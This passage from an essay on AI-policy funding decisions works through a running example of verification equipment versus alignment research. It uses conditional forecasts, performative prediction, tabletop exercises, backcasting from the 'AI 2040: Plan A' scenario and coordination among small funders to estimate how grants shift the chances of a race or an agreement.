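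### Forecasts for each choice

A funder could instead ask forecasters for two probabilities, one for each choice. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments ask such questions. They think decision-makers have made little use of forecasts partly because knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening doesn't show them whether a particular action would change that chance. They want forecasters to estimate how timelines or capabilities would differ under different investments or diplomatic strategies, and they expect that senior officials will need to direct this work for it to become routine.

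The foundation could ask forecasters for the chance of an enforced agreement by 2032 if verification equipment is ready by 2029, and the chance if it isn't. The difference between the two answers would be an estimate of the shift. But small differences are hard to measure. If each forecast has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the error in the difference has a standard deviation of about 7 points, nearly as large as the break-even shift. Asking the same people both questions helps, because any error common to both answers cancels out. Still, nobody can check both forecasts against events, because the equipment will either be ready by 2029 or not.

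An accurate pair of forecasts can still mislead funders about an investment's effect. Suppose there is a 25% chance that talks between governments are going well. An agreement follows in 50% of those cases and in 10% of the others, or 20% overall. Funders pay for equipment in 80% of the cases where talks are going well and in 20% of the others, but the equipment has no effect on the talks. A forecaster who knew all this would give an agreement a 33% chance if funders pay and a 13% chance if they don't. The gap of 20 points is far above the break-even, but it exists only because funders tend to pay when an agreement is already more likely.

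Decision theorists have argued over this distinction for decades. In Jeffrey's theory, people calculate the probability of each state given their choice. This solves the disarmament problem but doesn't separate what a choice causes from what it only indicates. Titelbaum describes a person in a bar who turns down a third cocktail because people who order one are more likely to become smokers. The link comes from a personality trait that the person already has or lacks, so refusing the drink doesn't help prevent smoking. Causal decision theorists therefore count only the effects of the choice itself.

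A funder can reduce the problem by wording the question carefully. It could ask forecasters to suppose that the foundation will decide by tossing a coin, because the result wouldn't depend on the state of the talks. It could also ask for separate forecasts for when the talks are going well and when they aren't. In the example, either method would show that the equipment makes no difference.

### Models in which the probabilities respond

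Analysts can also use a model in which the chance of each future depends on what the funder buys. Jones's formula for AI safety spending does this for a single risk, extinction, which becomes less likely as spending rises. The weak point is the curve that links spending to probability, which may be little more than a guess.

Acting on today's probabilities and revising the plan each year as they change may not lead to the best plan, even if it seems easier. Machine-learning researchers study a similar problem called performative prediction, in which acting on a prediction changes the outcome being predicted. They have found that repeated updating can settle on an answer that looks right but isn't the best available.

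In the running example, suppose verification technology shifts 10 percentage points of probability from racing to an agreement, but only while the foundation keeps funding it, and the other investments don't change the probabilities. The world's expected score is then 51.8 with verification, which is better than the 50.5 with alignment research.

A year later, the foundation's analysts report that the chances are now 30% for slow progress, 40% for racing and 30% for an agreement. If they treat these figures as fixed, alignment research appears to be worth 53.9 and verification 51.8, so the foundation switches. The chance of an agreement then falls back to 20%, and the expected score drops to 50.5. Alignment research still looks best on those figures, so the foundation doesn't switch back. Every forecast was accurate, but the analysts never asked how switching would change the probabilities.

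To avoid this trap, the analysts have to compare each investment using the probabilities it would produce, which they still have to estimate. In some models of AI races, better information makes restraint easier, while in others it makes disaster more likely. The analysts should therefore test curves that slope in opposite directions as well as curves of different steepness. If verification is the best choice only on curves with a large favourable effect, the foundation would be betting on that effect by funding verification.

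### Games in which other people respond

In a tabletop exercise, people play governments and companies and decide how to respond to one another, so nobody needs to write down a curve. The AI Futures Project runs such an exercise and values it because each player pursues the goals of an assigned role, so the story rarely depends on someone ignoring their own interests. The group compares AI policy to a military plan, which should take some account of how the enemy might react.

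The foundation could run the same exercise with and without working verification equipment. The organisers would need players who understand the institutions they represent, and referees who decide what the technology can do. A player representing China's government might refuse inspections for a reason the foundation had never considered, or a company might use the promise of inspections as an excuse to race until they began. Such discoveries could lead the foundation to change the equipment's design.

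The exercise would be much less useful for measuring the shift. If equipment raised the chance of an agreement from 20% to 30%, the organisers would need nearly 300 games with it and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Even then, they would be measuring how the players behave under the referees' assumptions, not how governments would behave.

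A reader of the AI Futures Project's post objected that leaders don't reliably follow their country's interests. The reader cited American tariffs as an example, and argued that a public insult from China's leader could change US policy even if neither country's incentives had changed. This objection is stronger against a mathematical model than against a game, because human players can take offence. But players who expect each other to be sensible may still leave out the behaviour that would wreck an agreement, so the organisers should ask some of them to act on pride or anger.

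### Working backwards from a chosen future

People who want to change the future can begin with the one they want and work out what has to happen first. Planners call this backcasting. One example is *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence. Its authors put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%, according to a summary of an interview with one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

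This approach is good at finding investments that look poor when the probabilities of different futures are treated as fixed. The plan needs equipment for checking data centres, tools for auditing AI research without exposing private data, and kits that limit existing chips to running AI models. It includes an estimate that the initial verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and then add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. A funder who tested the equipment only against the most likely futures might never pay for it, which would make the agreement even less likely.

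But equipment could be essential to Plan A and still barely make it more likely, if the obstacle is that neither government wants a deal. The funder therefore still needs to estimate how much the equipment would change the probability of Plan A.

Reaching the chosen future may not be enough either. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the world follows Plan A. He also worries that the deal could collapse. Countries would have kept building computing power while it was in force, so a new race could begin with ten or even a hundred times as much as they had at the start. The plan therefore calls for destroying the data centres built since the deal began if the deal breaks down.

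The break-even shift changes a great deal if agreements can collapse. Suppose half of the additional agreements that verification technology brings about fall apart, and the race that follows scores 10 instead of 20. Moving probability away from racing is then worth

0.5 × 76 + 0.5 × 10 − 20 = 23

points per unit instead of 56. Verification now has to move 18.7 percentage points to beat alignment research, compared with 7.7 before. A funder who works backwards from a lasting agreement could easily overlook this, because collapse isn't part of the future it has chosen.

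Some steps would be useful even without the agreement. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress relies heavily on American progress, so slowing American progress would slow China's too. If he is right, American rules could provide some extra time before any treaty exists. The case for funding such a step depends much less on completing the plan.

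### Can a small funder ignore its influence?

A foundation with 1% of the field's money can't safely treat the future as fixed, even if its grants barely change the chance of a race, because its direct gains are small too. If gains are proportional to spending, giving its 1% to alignment research adds only 0.075 points to the expected score, compared with no investment. Moving 0.1 percentage points of probability from racing to an agreement would add 0.04 points, more than half as much. Moving 0.15 percentage points from slow progress to racing would cancel the gain from alignment research.

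Whether an investment can be tested against fixed futures depends on its steering effect relative to its direct gain, not on the absolute size of either. A small grant to help hospitals replace vulnerable software has an obvious direct benefit and little influence on AI development, so the foundation can safely test it this way. A grant of the same size for drafting inspection rules might do almost all its good by making an agreement more likely. It will probably have no effect on the negotiations, but a one-in-a-thousand chance that it decides the outcome still raises the probability of an agreement by a tenth of a percentage point.

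Small funders can also miss what they could achieve together. Suppose 100 equal funders supply all the field's money, and all of them pay for alignment research. Each one that switches to verification moves 0.1 percentage points from racing to an agreement, and the gains from the two investments add up. If a share s of the funders switch, the expected score is

50.5 − 0.9s + 2.2s².

One funder that switches alone lowers the score by about 0.009, so a funder acting alone is right to stay with alignment research. If all 100 switch, the score rises to 51.8. Switching raises the score only if at least 41 funders do it. The equipment is useful only under an agreement, so each funder's purchase becomes more valuable as the others make an agreement more likely.

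Funders who read the same research and hire similar advisers may well make the same choice, but that doesn't justify each of them in counting the others' grants as a result of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses two isolated people who think so alike that each one's choice is strong evidence of the other's. Causal decision theorists hold that neither choice causes the other, so neither person should act as though it did.

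Funders can coordinate, however. One could offer to pay for verification if 40 others do the same, or they could set up a joint fund and compare the investments at that scale. The relevant shift would then be the one that all their money could produce together. Looking at the combined effect would also reveal a shared mistake. If each of the 100 funders' alignment grants moved 0.2 percentage points of probability from slow progress to racing, together they would move 20 points, just enough to make the whole field's spending worse than nothing.
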